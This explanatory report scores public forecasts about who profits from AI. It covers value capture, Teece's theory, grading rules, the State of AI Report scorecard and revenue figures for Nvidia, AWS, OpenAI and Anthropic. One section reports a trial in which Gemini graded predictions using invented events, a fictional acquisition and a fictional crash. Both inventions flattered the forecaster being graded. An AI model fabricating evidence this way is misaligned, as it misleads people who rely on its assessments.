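# The Track Record of Predictions About Who Profits from AI

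## What does it mean to capture value from AI?

Predictions about who profits from AI are forecasts of which companies will keep the money that artificial intelligence generates. They multiplied after 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that introduced the wider public to generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request. Since then, investors, analysts and AI companies have named chip makers, cloud providers, model developers, application companies and owners of data as the winners. Many of these forecasts contradict one another, and by December 2026 enough has happened to check many of them. Checking them first requires defining some terms, because people who say a company "won" often mean different things.

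### Value created and value captured

A technology creates value when it makes people better off than they would be without it. A firm captures the part of that value that it keeps as profit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a customer would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot, the provider charges $20, and serving the customer costs $18. The customer gains $30 and the provider gains $2, for a total of $32. If a rival offers an equally good chatbot for $19 and the provider has to match it, the total stays at $32, but the provider's share falls from $2 to $1. This pressure is strongest for commodities, which are products so similar to their rivals that buyers choose on price. Competition then pushes the price towards the cost of production.

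Economists call the customer's $30 "consumer surplus." Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, tried to measure it for AI chatbots in the United States. In March 2026 they asked 1,908 users whether they would give up all such tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They estimated from the answers that the average user would want $124.50, which comes to about $172 billion a year across 115 million users. They compared this with the sellers' consumer revenue, an estimated $14.2 billion worldwide in 2025. A July 2026 update, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, raised the surplus estimate to $183 billion.

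The comparison is rough. Nobody had to give up a chatbot, and a minority of users with very high valuations accounts for most of the total, since half would have given theirs up for about $11. The revenue figure covers the whole world but leaves out sales to businesses. An earlier pair of figures, both for the US, matches better. In a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated the US surplus for 2024 at $97 billion and the US generative AI revenue of four large sellers at about $7 billion. In both comparisons, users gained more than ten times the sellers' revenue, from which the sellers still had to pay their costs.

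Gaps of this size have precedents. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the gains from innovation between 1948 and 2001, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004). He counted only profit beyond the normal return on investment and risk. Innovators captured about 7% of the benefit in the first year, and that profit then shrank by about 20% a year as patents expired, rivals copied the idea or something better came along. So if an improvement yields $100 of benefit every year, the innovator keeps $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 by the tenth, while customers continue to benefit.

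The 2.2% is an average over most of the private economy, and the share varies widely. Drug makers with strong patents may keep a large fraction of the gain, while users get nearly all of it in weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public. Even 2% of an enormous benefit can make a company rich. The estimate also shows how investors could have been right about a technology but overestimated how much of the gain its makers would keep. Nordhaus calculated that if computer, software and telecommunications firms could have kept 90% of the gains from their faster innovation after 1995, their value should have risen by about $6 trillion, which is close to what happened by 2000. At the historical rate of capture, the justified rise was $400 billion, one-fifteenth as much.

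### The layers of the industry

AI reaches its users through a chain of suppliers, and forecasters usually pick one stage, or layer, as the winner. At the bottom, chip companies such as Nvidia design the processors that developers use to train and run large models. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services install chips in data centers and rent out the computing power. Model developers such as Anthropic use that power to train general-purpose models, and then to run them each time a customer sends a request, which engineers call inference. Application companies build products for particular uses on top of a model. Adobe, for example, sells image generation inside Photoshop.

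Data owners supply the model layer. Developers train their models on huge collections of web pages, which have included content from Reddit and the New York Times, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Who Profits the Most From Generative AI?* Some economists treat data as a separate layer. In *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) list data as one of five layers.

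A layer is a kind of business, and one company can be in several. Frost and colleagues found that the largest listed US AI firms each operated in about two of the five layers in the early 2000s, and more recently in three to four. *Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, treats GPT-4 as a model and ChatGPT as an application for querying it, though OpenAI owns both. A good year for Alphabet, Google's parent company, is therefore weak evidence about whether clouds, models or applications did best.

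### Following $100 through the layers

In this invented example, a customer pays $100 to an application company, which pays $60 of that to a model developer. The developer pays $45 to a cloud company, which spends $20 on chips. Each firm also has other direct costs of serving customers, such as electricity or manufacturing, and overheads such as research and office staff.

| Layer (invented figures) | Revenue | Paid to the layer below | Other direct costs | Overheads | Operating profit | Gross margin |
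|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | $100 | $60 | $5 | $29 | $6 | 35% |
| Models | $60 | $45 | $3 | $17 | −$5 | 20% |
| Cloud | $45 | $20 | $7 | $5 | $13 | 40% |
| Chips | $20 | $0 | $5 | $5 | $10 | 75% |
| All four | $225 | $125 | $20 | $56 | $24 | |

The customer paid only $100, but the four firms report a total of $225 in revenue because the same dollars are counted again each time one firm pays another. Adding up profits avoids this double counting, since each firm subtracts what it pays to the next. The four profits total $24, which, added to the $76 spent on other direct costs and overheads, equals the original $100. The model developer spends $5 more than it takes in, and its investors cover the difference.

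The double counting is large. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a regulatory filing, puts Nvidia's data center sales for a single quarter at $107.6 billion. Of that, $60.1 billion came from "hyperscale" customers (very large cloud and internet companies), which count the same money as a cost. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the chips, while a buyer normally spreads the expense over the years it expects to use them. During a building boom, chip companies can therefore report profit well before cloud companies report the full cost.

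### Five measures, several winners

In the invented example, the application company has the highest revenue, the cloud company the highest operating profit and the chip maker the highest gross margin. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of serving customers. Operating profit is the amount left after subtracting overheads as well. A forecast that said only "the cloud will win" would be right if judged by operating profit but wrong if judged by revenue or gross margin.

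Revenue is the easiest measure to find but the weakest evidence of value capture. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says AI companies' revenue is rising at historically fast rates, but computing costs are also reaching record levels. Gross margin is better evidence, but it depends on which costs a company treats as direct. A model developer that counts inference as a direct cost and training as research can report a healthy gross margin and a large operating loss for the same year. Of the five measures, operating profit is closest to what economists mean by value capture, although it still includes the ordinary return on investment that Nordhaus excluded.

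Market share depends on whether one counts use or revenue. Anyone can download and run an open model's trained weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, while a closed model is available only as a service. Open models account for about a third of the world's AI use but about 4% of the revenue, according to figures from the software organization Mozilla in Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it has an interest in the debate, but the pattern is plausible because a developer has little power to charge for a model that anyone can run.

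Stock market value is a different kind of measure because it reflects the profits investors expect in the future. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, a gross margin of 74.8% and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Operating profit was a record $77.5 billion, but the shares fell by about 13% after the announcement, according to AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026). The company was also facing a change of leadership and an accounting investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, so the fall may not have reflected investors' view of the AI business alone.

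Valuations of younger companies depend almost entirely on expectations of future profit. In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, asked what would justify a rumored price of $2 trillion for Anthropic. Assuming that Anthropic keeps 30% of revenue as after-tax operating profit and that investors require a 10% annual return, it would need close to $1.2 trillion in yearly revenue if the AI market matures in ten years, and close to $2 trillion if that takes fifteen. Because a high valuation is a prediction about value capture, it is hard to use it to score other predictions. A valuation also covers a whole company, so Alphabet's share price doesn't show how much of its value comes from its cloud business.

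### Teece's account of who profits from an invention

In a 1986 paper, the economist David Teece offered an influential explanation of why inventors so often lose out to others. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that paper, opens with the British company EMI, which brought the CAT scanner to the United States in 1973. The scanner produces cross-sectional images of the body. EMI lost the market lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. Its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention in October 1979, the same year the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI into a takeover.

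Two conditions explain most of the outcome. The first is how easily rivals can copy the invention. Patents, secrecy or sheer difficulty protect some inventions, such as the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, while others are almost impossible to protect once they are public. EMI's rivals could take a scanner apart and copy its essential features. The second is who controls the complementary assets, which are the things a firm needs to sell an invention, such as factories, distribution, service staff and a trusted name. Hospitals buying scanners needed training and maintenance. EMI could offer little of either, while General Electric and Technicare, another competitor, already had both, along with experienced sales forces.

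The two conditions work in combination. An inventor whose product is hard to copy has time to build or buy whatever else it needs, or can license the invention and collect fees. When copying is easy, who profits depends on whether the complementary assets are scarce. Generic assets, such as a plant that can make any brand of running shoe, give nobody much bargaining power. Specialized assets that rivals cannot quickly reproduce give their owners more, and Teece argues that in the extreme case those owners could take all of the profit. Investors use the word "moat" for a lasting advantage that stops rivals from competing away a firm's profits. In Teece's account, a scarce complementary asset can be a moat even for a firm that invented nothing.

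Complementary assets matter less early in an industry's life, when companies compete over designs. Once one design prevails, competition shifts to price, volumes grow, and access to manufacturing and distribution starts to determine how much each company earns. A forecast based on complementary assets can therefore look wrong for several years before it comes true, which makes it hard to score.

Azoulay and colleagues applied this reasoning to generative AI. They doubted that patents or secrecy would keep capable newcomers out for long, but thought that unwritten know-how and secret model weights protected the pioneers for the time being. They expected lasting advantage to come from six complementary assets: computing, the capacity to serve models to users, safety procedures, influence over benchmarks, non-public training data, and the improvements a model gains from its users' activity.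 They predicted a concentrated market in which a few large firms control the models and most newcomers end up building applications.

The theory is also weak as a forecasting tool, because the items on the list belong to different companies. People betting on chip makers or on data owners can both cite Teece, since computing and data can each be scarce. The theory yields a testable claim only once the forecaster says which asset will stay scarce, and that is hard to judge even for someone watching the industry closely. Teece's other main case was the IBM personal computer of 1981, an ordinary machine that succeeded because of IBM's name, its access to retailers and the thousands of products that other firms made for it. Teece saw that makers of compatible machines were already weakening IBM's position, but judged that the returns must still have been attractive. However, IBM had bought the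 processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, which could also sell to the imitators, and over the following decades they earned far more from the PC than IBM did.

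## How can a claim about business strategy be scored?

Most public claims about AI profits, like forecasts based on Teece's theory, are too vague to check as stated. The speaker names a winner but leaves out the measure, the date and the size of the effect. No official body grades such claims, so the verdicts in the following tables are judgments made under the rules below. A reader who applies the same rules may still disagree with some verdicts.

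### Which claims count

A claim can be scored only if the original is available and dated 2022 or later. The original is necessary because people often remember a forecast as more precise or more cautious than it was. The claim must also be about prices, profits, market share or bargaining power. A forecast that a model will pass a medical exam doesn't count, even if it is accurate, because it doesn't cover who will make money.

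There must also be an outcome that would prove the claim wrong. In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, the venture capitalist and former Facebook executive Chamath Palihapitiya said that Meta, Facebook's parent company, was well positioned in AI because it knew so much about its users. In June 2026, according to Axios (2026), he said the company had "completely fumbled" its opportunity. Both statements can be true, because a well-positioned company can waste its position. The 2022 claim could have been scored if Palihapitiya had named a result, such as Meta earning more than Google from AI services by a certain year.

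Many investors and executives have predicted that AI models will become commodities. If 30 of the 40 claims on a list were versions of that prediction, the forecasters' overall record would depend mostly on whether it came true. Each argument therefore gets one row, normally for an early speaker who stated it fully. A second speaker gets a row only for adding a different reason, measure or deadline, and nobody gets a second row for repeating a claim. The rows are still not independent, since a collapse in Anthropic's revenue would change several verdicts at once.

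The tables are also not a fair sample of predictions, because journalists and rivals quote bold claims for years and forget dull ones. The overall share of correct predictions therefore matters less than how claims that disagreed about the same thing compare.

### Turning a claim into a test

A test consists of an observable condition and a date. The grader starts with the measure closest to the speaker's own words. The choice of measure can decide the verdict, as the $100 example showed. The threshold is the number the speaker gave, or one the grader has to supply if the speaker gave none.

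Anyone scoring a claim in December 2026 already knows roughly how things turned out and may unintentionally pick the measure that gives the expected answer. This bias can't be fully removed, but it helps to rely on the speaker's words and on figures that were available on the day of the claim. It also helps to repeat the test with an easier and a harder threshold to see whether the verdict depends on the exact number. If it does, the claim is at best partly right and may be too vague to score.

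If the speaker gave a date, that date is the deadline, and a forecast that comes true late counts as wrong. If the speaker said only that something will happen, the deadline is December 2026, provided the claim is at least two years old by then. Younger undated claims stay open. This default gives claims from 2022 about four years to come true and claims from 2024 only two or three, and a different cut-off would change some verdicts. Claims about "the long run" get no default date, because adding one would change what the speaker said. They stay open if the speaker named something observable to wait for, and otherwise count as too vague.

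Many claims have several parts, and parts that can come true independently need separate verdicts. Others depend on a condition, such as "if open models catch up, prices will collapse." That claim can be right or wrong only if open models do catch up. Until then it remains open, and if they haven't caught up by the deadline, it is not scored. A claim whose condition already contains the result, such as "if models become commodities, their makers will have little pricing power," is true by definition and deserves no credit.

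A claim such as "Open models could hurt OpenAI" can't be proved wrong, because "could" allows for either outcome. Words such as "probably," "basically" and "I think" still commit the speaker to one outcome, so claims that use them get the same test as unhedged claims. This is a little unfair to cautious speakers, who get the same score when wrong as people who expressed no doubt.

The table shows how the five verdicts apply to a hypothetical claim from 2024: "Price competition will push Company X's gross margin below 50% in 2025." The margin at the time was 65%.

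| Verdict | When it applies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The outcome met the whole test by the deadline | The 2025 margin was 46% |
| Partly right | The direction was right but the size was not, or only part of the claim came true | The 2025 margin was 54% |
| Wrong | The outcome failed the test at the deadline, whatever happened later | The margin stayed at 65% in 2025 and fell to 46% in 2026 |
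| Still open | The deadline, or an observable event that the speaker named, lies ahead | The same claim about 2028 |
| Too vague to score | Nothing observable would settle it, or reasonable tests give opposite answers | "Margins will come under pressure" |

A "too vague" verdict favors the speaker, because the claim can no longer count as a miss. A forecaster with two correct predictions and eight vague ones has a worse record than a forecaster with two correct predictions and no others, even though neither has been wrong.

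### A worked example: models with "no economic value"

In February 2024, Palihapitiya discussed AI investing on *E165* of the All-In Podcast, which he co-hosts. "I think foundational models will have no economic value," he said, referring to the general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI sell. He expected them to be "broadly available and entirely free." He predicted that open models would destroy the value of all models, and that the money would go to suppliers of "picks and shovels," such as AI hardware, and to owners of private data.

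This is three forecasts, because hardware makers could prosper while data owners earned nothing, or the other way round. The forecast about models is the boldest and the hardest to score. Palihapitiya gave no date, and the natural reading is that he was describing a mature market, where growth has slowed and the surviving companies have settled into their positions. If closed models are still making money in 2027, or even in 2030, a defender can reply that the market isn't mature yet. The defender can also cite those profits as evidence of immaturity, when they should count against the claim.

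Someone could rescue the claim by defining maturity in advance, for instance as the first year in which the industry's revenue grows by less than 10%. Palihapitiya's words don't contain such a definition, so as a claim about a mature market it is too vague to score. Two narrower versions can be scored:

- At the end of 2026, no company is taking in more than $1 billion a year from selling access to its own closed models.
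- In 2028, no company that mainly sells access to its own closed models makes an operating profit.

The revenue version follows from the phrase "entirely free," since a free product brings in no sales, and it is wrong. Catenaa (2026), a news site, reported that Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $30 billion in April 2026, up from $9 billion in late 2025. Company accounts would be better evidence, but the reported figure would have to be thirty times too high to change the verdict. Some of the money may pay for applications, such as coding tools, rather than the underlying models, but even a tenth of it would be three times the $1 billion threshold.

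The profit version is still open. It is the better test of value capture, but it could come true for the wrong reason. A model developer might earn a large surplus on every request it serves and still report a loss because it spends the surplus on training the next model. That loss would reflect a choice to invest, and wouldn't show that competition had made models worthless. A grader in 2029 would also need to check the gross margin and which costs it included.

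Part of Palihapitiya's argument has held up. Open models are widely used and earn little, as the Mozilla figures in the previous section suggest. The weak step was inferring that cheap open models would make closed ones worthless. An investor who heard the podcast in 2024 had to decide within a few years whether to buy shares in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the evidence so far suggests the claim was bad guidance for that decision.

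Paraphrases can change a claim like this substantially. Summify's *E165*, an automated summary of the episode, limits the prediction to models trained on open data. That may be accurate to the conversation, but leading developers train on licensed and private material too, so a defender could also argue that the prediction never applied to them.

The test also has to use Palihapitiya's original words from 2024, not his later restatements. In his investment firm's 2026 annual letter (Social Capital, 2026), he wrote that "the model layer is commoditizing fast" and compared models to electricity. A few months later, according to Axios, he described three winning pillars of AI, one of which was OpenAI and Anthropic dominating the American market for closed models. The two statements are compatible, since a company can dominate an unprofitable market, but they give different impressions.

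Palihapitiya also had a stake. He invested in Groq, a maker of AI hardware, about ten years ago, so he stood to gain if people believed that profits would go to hardware. Social Capital reported to its supporters that Nvidia licensed Groq for $20 billion at the end of 2025. A stake doesn't affect the verdict. It gives a person a reason to promote an opinion, but also a reason to have thought about it carefully. The tables record stakes so that readers can judge whether people with a stake did better or worse than others.

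### Scoring forecasts that come with probabilities

A forecast that states a probability can be graded more finely than "right" or "wrong." The standard measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the probability, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to every question takes no knowledge and scores 0.25 each time, so a forecaster who averages above 0.25 has done worse than that.

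Squaring the errors penalizes misplaced confidence heavily. Suppose two forecasters make the same ten predictions and seven come true. The first gave each a 70% chance and scores 0.09 on the seven hits and 0.49 on the three misses, an average of 0.21. The second gave each a 90% chance and scores 0.01 on the hits and 0.81 on the misses, an average of 0.25, which is the same score as answering 50% every time.

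Almost nobody attaches a probability to a strategy claim about AI. A grader could guess one, but the score would depend on that guess. A failed forecast scores 0.49 if "I think" means 70% and 0.81 if it means 90%. Most speakers also made only one or two claims that can be checked, and an average of two scores is a poor measure of skill. Forecasting tournaments avoid both problems by asking many people for probabilities on the same dated questions. For the claims in the tables, the five verdicts are the best available substitute, although a confident error and a hesitant one get the same verdict.

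### Comparing a forecast with "nothing changes"

A hit rate means little unless we know how hard the questions were. The simplest check is to compare it with the hit rate of an imaginary forecaster who always predicts no change. Suppose there are ten questions about unusual events, such as a takeover or a price collapse, and two of the events occur. The forecaster who always answers "no" is right on eight questions. A specialist who predicts two events, one of which happens, is also right on eight, with one false prediction and one missed event. Both score 80%, even though only the specialist provided useful information by correctly predicting an event.

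A forecast of no change can also be hard to beat because people who make public predictions prefer dramatic ones. If a claim in the tables turns out right, and a forecast of no change would have been right too, the speaker deserves some credit for resisting a fashionable story but hasn't shown an ability to foresee change.

A forecast of "no change" can mean that a quantity will stay at its current level or that it will keep changing at its recent rate. Claims about market shares and gross margins are best compared with the level on the date of the claim. For revenue and prices, which have moved quickly for years, a continuation of the recent rate of change is the better baseline. For example, a forecast that Anthropic's revenue would stay at its late-2025 level would have been off by more than a factor of three by April, while a forecast that recent growth would continue might have come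 much closer.

### The State of AI Report's record

Few commentators publish their own misses. Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report*, an annual survey of AI research, business and policy, has one of the longest public records of doing so. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the following year, and the next edition grades each one as a hit, a partial or a miss. *State of AI Report* (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among the 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if each partial counts as half a hit. The ten forecasts from 2025 did unusually badly, with two hits, five partials and three misses.

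These percentages come from difficult questions, because the forecasts name particular events with a deadline of about a year. The forecasters note that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing." They have not published what that strategy would have scored on the same 69 questions, so readers can't tell how much skill the 57% represents.

The forecasts made from 2018 to 2024 scored 75% on industry, 44% on hardware and 38% on investment, again with half credit for partly correct ones. These samples are too small to show that business strategy is easier to predict than deals. The investment figure rests on four forecasts, so turning one miss into a hit would raise it to 63%. The industry figure rests on ten, most of which have nothing to do with profits, such as the predictions that self-driving cars would remain largely at the research stage and that new audio tools would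 attract 100,000 developers. Only one, about payment for training data, concerns bargaining power.

The full scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), contains about five forecasts from 2022 or later that bear on value capture. The last column applies the stricter rules above to the authors' reasons.

| Year | Forecast for the next 12 months | Published grade | Authors' reason | Stricter verdict |
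|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A major site built on user-generated content, such as Reddit, makes a paid deal with an AI developer over training data | Hit | OpenAI licensed data from Shutterstock for six years | Partly right |
| 2022 | Nvidia's dominance leads to the closure or cut-price sale of a well-known chip start-up | Miss | Valuations fell, but no such closure or sale took place | Wrong |
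| 2023 | A large AI company acquires or builds a company that makes inference chips | Hit | OpenAI's chief executive was reportedly raising money, and large cloud companies were designing chips | Wrong if "builds" is left out |
| 2024 | Challengers make no meaningful dent in Nvidia's market position | Hit | Competitors failed to take significant share | Right |
| 2025 | AI agents handle over 5% of a major retailer's online sales, and advertising spending on agents reaches $5 billion | Miss | The authors found no evidence for either threshold | Wrong |

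Three of the five forecasts were right by the published grades, but only one was right and one partly right by the stricter grades. The one clear success, about Nvidia, was a forecast of no change. Five forecasts are too few to show whether Air Street is good or bad at predicting who profits, but they do show how much the score depends on the grader. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* counts the Shutterstock deal as a success, and one can argue that Shutterstock relies on user-generated content because its contributors submit the pictures it sells. But Shutterstock already made its money by selling licenses, so its deal is weaker evidence for the forecast than a deal with a discussion site like Reddit would be.

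The chip forecast raises a more serious problem. The authors state that they never edit the original wording after publication, yet according to a note on their scorecard, the 2024 edition "broadened" this forecast to "acquires or builds." The reasons they give for scoring it as a hit don't involve an acquisition. They disclosed the change, and they may have thought building chips fit the spirit of the prediction. But being able to broaden a forecast after seeing the result gives a forecaster a scoring advantage.

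Other grades also involved generous readings. In 2022 the authors predicted that investors would put more than $100 million into "dedicated AI Alignment organisations," groups that work to make AI systems do what people intend. They marked the prediction correct because Anthropic raised money, although Anthropic is a model developer that also does safety research. The scorecard cites an investment of up to $4 billion in September 2023, while the list of successful calls cites $450 million raised that May. Either sum passes the threshold, but it is unclear whether Anthropic was the kind of organization the forecast described.

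Some of the grading is strict. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. It didn't, and they still counted the prediction as a miss after chips became central to American export controls. They did the same with a 2023 forecast that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model. They conclude from cases like these that their misses had more to do with timing than direction. The examples fit that conclusion, but it is also convenient for any forecaster, since nearly every missed prediction about a growing industry can be called early.

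Air Street is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and it benefits from a reputation for foresight. Nathan Benaich, its founder and the report's editor, has acknowledged conflicts of interest without specifying them, according to *The Year AI Went Industrial*. The record is valuable because Air Street publishes the wording of its predictions and its reasons, which allows outsiders to dispute the grades.

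### What happens when chatbots do the grading

Another published self-assessment tested whether AI could do the scoring. In *AI predictions 2025 report card*, Taylor-Watt marked each of sixteen predictions about 2025 out of ten and asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to do the same. Taylor-Watt and Claude both gave an overall mark of 6.8, while ChatGPT gave 6 and Gemini gave 8.

Taylor-Watt and the three chatbots all gave 9 to the prediction that AI assistants would gain "meaningful persistent memory." They gave 0, 0, 0 and 2 to the prediction that OpenAI would rename ChatGPT "Chat," which didn't happen. Their marks for the prediction that the AI investment bubble would "start to deflate" ranged from 5 to 9. Some of that gap came from invented evidence, but Claude and ChatGPT also differed by two points because it is unclear whether a few market scares count as the start of a deflation.

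Gemini's marks were unreliable because it based some of them on invented events. It gave 10 out of 10 to a prediction that Microsoft or Amazon would buy a major AI start-up, citing Microsoft's $9.5 billion purchase of a company called Synapse AI. No such purchase had taken place, and when Taylor-Watt challenged the claim, Gemini's reply described Synapse AI as a "fictional placeholder." The market crash it cited as proof of the deflating bubble was also fictional. Both errors favored the forecaster whose work Gemini was marking. This was one informal trial with 2025 models, but it illustrates why a verdict needs a source that someone can check.

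### Labels for the reasoning behind a claim

People can reach a true conclusion by luck, so a correct claim doesn't show that the reasoning was good. The tables therefore give each claim one of five labels based on the speaker's argument.

Trend extrapolation assumes that a recent trend will continue. If the Anthropic figures above kept growing at the rate that took them from $9 billion to $30 billion, they would reach $100 billion after one more period of the same length and about $330 billion after two. The method doesn't include a theory of why customers are buying, so it is hard to dispute while the trend lasts but can't predict when the trend will stop.

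A historical analogy uses an earlier industry as a guide. Activant Capital, an investment firm, noted that open-source software leads in databases and machine learning tools, and used such cases to ask whether open AI models would also win. It is hard to know which precedent to choose. In the Social Capital letter, Palihapitiya wrote that value in oil concentrated in refining and transport, value in railroads lay in control of the network, and value on the internet went to platforms that owned the users, after companies that laid fiber had gone bankrupt. Someone can therefore cite railroads to support a bet on infrastructure or the internet to support one on applications.

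Claims labeled economic theory rely on a general mechanism, such as how easily rivals can enter a market or how much it costs a customer to switch. Teece's argument about complementary assets is an example. These claims can explain why a profit should last, but using them to identify a particular company usually requires a further judgment about the facts.

Scarce-input reasoning is the view that profit goes to whoever supplies what is scarce. Palihapitiya's 2024 bet on hardware and private data followed this reasoning. By 2026 he saw the shortage elsewhere. He argued in the letter that silicon was not the real bottleneck, because factories can make many kinds of chip on one production line, whereas a plant for one type of battery can't switch to another. He expected value to concentrate in critical minerals, chemical processing, energy storage and the parts that make robots move. The usual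 objection is that high profits encourage people to find substitutes or expand supply. In an example from the letter itself, a certain kind of memory chip looked like a bottleneck until engineers found ways around it.

Technical convergence is the argument that because rival models are becoming equally capable, their makers will earn similar, and usually low, profits. Palihapitiya's forecast about worthless models gets this label. The argument needs an extra step, because products that perform alike on tests may still differ in speed, reliability or how well they fit into a customer's work. *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (Rolfes, 2026), published by the research firm PitchBook, argues the opposite, that "the priciest tokens do the cheapest work." Developers charge for their models by the token, a small piece of text, and a model with expensive tokens can cost less overall if it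 finishes the job with fewer of them or needs less correction.

Speakers often combine several arguments, so the label describes the one the conclusion needs. For example, a forecast that Nvidia will stay dominant because chips are scarce counts as scarce-input reasoning even if the speaker also mentions Nvidia's recent growth. The labels describe the reasons people gave in public, which may not be the reasons that convinced them, especially if they had already invested.

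## Which layer has earned the money so far?

Chip makers have earned most of the profit from AI so far. Nvidia's operating profit of $77.5 billion in the quarter to October 2026 was more than twice Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year. Cloud companies are profitable too, although much of their profit comes from ordinary computing. OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly sell access to their own models, have grown faster than either group. But OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 was larger than its revenue, and Anthropic has made a small operating loss so far in 2026.

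### Revenue and profit since 2023

The table shows revenue, then operating profit or loss, in billions of dollars. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so its year to January 2024 appears under 2023. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Period | Nvidia (chips) | Amazon Web Services (cloud) | OpenAI (models) | Anthropic (models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 60.9 / 33.0 | 90.8 / 24.6 | – | Run-rate of 0.09 in January 2024 |
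| 2024 | 130.5 / 81.5 | 107.6 / 39.8 | 3.7 / – | Run-rate of 1 at year-end |
| 2025 | 215.9 / 130.4 | 128.7 / 45.6 | 13.1 / −20.9 | 4.6 / worse than −8 |
| Latest quarter of 2026 | 115.8 / 77.5 | – | Run-rate above 40 in August | 17.0 / −0.6 |

The Nvidia and Amazon figures come from the companies' published results. OpenAI's 2025 accounts became public through the journalist Ed Zitron and were verified by the Financial Times, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI's other figures come from *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?*, an essay by the venture capital firm Wing VC. Anthropic's 2025 results come from *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026). Its early run-rates, which are recent revenue scaled up to a year, come from the investment firm InterCapital.

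Nvidia's annual revenue grew about three and a half times in two years, and its operating profit grew fourfold. Its gross margin was 71.1% in the last full year and 75.0% in that year's final quarter, according to Suzuki Shoten's *Decomposing the AI Value Chain in the Agentic Era*. In the quarter to October 2026 it was 74.8%. The data center business, which now brings in 93% of revenue, is still growing. Its sales were $89.0 billion in the quarter to July, according to The Primer Desk (2026), and $107.6 billion in the next quarter. If chips had become a commodity, the margin should have fallen as volumes rose, but so far it hasn't.

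The cloud column is weaker evidence about AI. Amazon Web Services was a large, profitable business before ChatGPT, and many of its customers still rent ordinary servers and storage. Amazon doesn't report AI profits separately, so the table shows that the cloud business stayed profitable during the boom but not how much of that profit came from AI.

Cloud companies have also spent heavily to get this growth. For 2026, Amazon planned about $200 billion of capital spending, Google $175 billion to $185 billion, Meta $115 billion to $135 billion, Microsoft more than $120 billion and Oracle about $50 billion, according to Pink Presentations' *AI Infrastructure & Datacenter*. These plans total at least $660 billion, although Meta builds mainly for its own use. They may already be out of date. By August, Goldman Sachs was projecting more than $1 trillion of AI investment for the year, according to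 Fortune (2026).

Such spending reduces cash long before it reduces profit, because companies record the expense over several years. Amazon's company-wide free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for buildings and equipment, fell from about $38 billion in 2024 to about $11 billion in 2025, even though the operating profit of its cloud business rose by almost $6 billion.

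Applications have no column because nobody publishes comparable accounts for them. Large software companies rarely report the profit on AI features separately, and most specialist application companies are private. The model columns also include some application revenue, since OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions and Anthropic sells coding tools.

### Two attempts to divide the money

Apoorv Agrawal, a partner at the investment firm Altimeter Capital, has made the best-known attempt to compare whole layers. In 2024 he estimated that semiconductors accounted for 83% of generative AI revenue and 87% of gross profit, according to andmaverick's *The AI Stack Isn't Flipping*. In a 2026 interview with The Stanford Review, he put revenue at $300 billion for semiconductors, $150 billion for infrastructure and $100 billion for applications. Those amounts are 55%, 27% and 18% of the total.

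On these estimates, chip makers' share of revenue fell by 28 percentage points in two years while their sales kept growing. Agrawal didn't give gross profits in the interview, so the 87% figure has no matching update. Chip makers' share of profit is probably still well above their share of revenue, given Nvidia's margin.

Agrawal's "applications" also seem to include the model developers. Just before giving the totals, he listed rumored run-rates of $45 billion for Anthropic, $30 billion for OpenAI and $5 billion to $10 billion for Google's Gemini. Those add up to at least $80 billion, which fits only in the $100 billion layer. If so, most of the growth at the top of his chart came from companies selling their own models. His figures don't show whether application companies or model developers have done better.

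Exponential View, a research group led by the writer Azeem Azhar, starts with the customer's payment and counts each dollar once, in the layer that keeps it after paying the layer below. Under this method, as described in The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, $100 of spending becomes $40 for the application, $30 for the model and $30 for hosting. Chips don't get a separate share because the hosting company pays for them out of its $30.

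Agrawal's three layers add up to $550 billion, while Exponential View estimates that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, according to Epoch AI, a research organization. Part of the gap is double counting, as in the earlier $100 example, because Agrawal adds up revenue across layers. Much of the rest is due to timing, because Agrawal counts a chip in full when the chip maker sells it, while Exponential View counts it gradually, as customers pay for the computing it provides.

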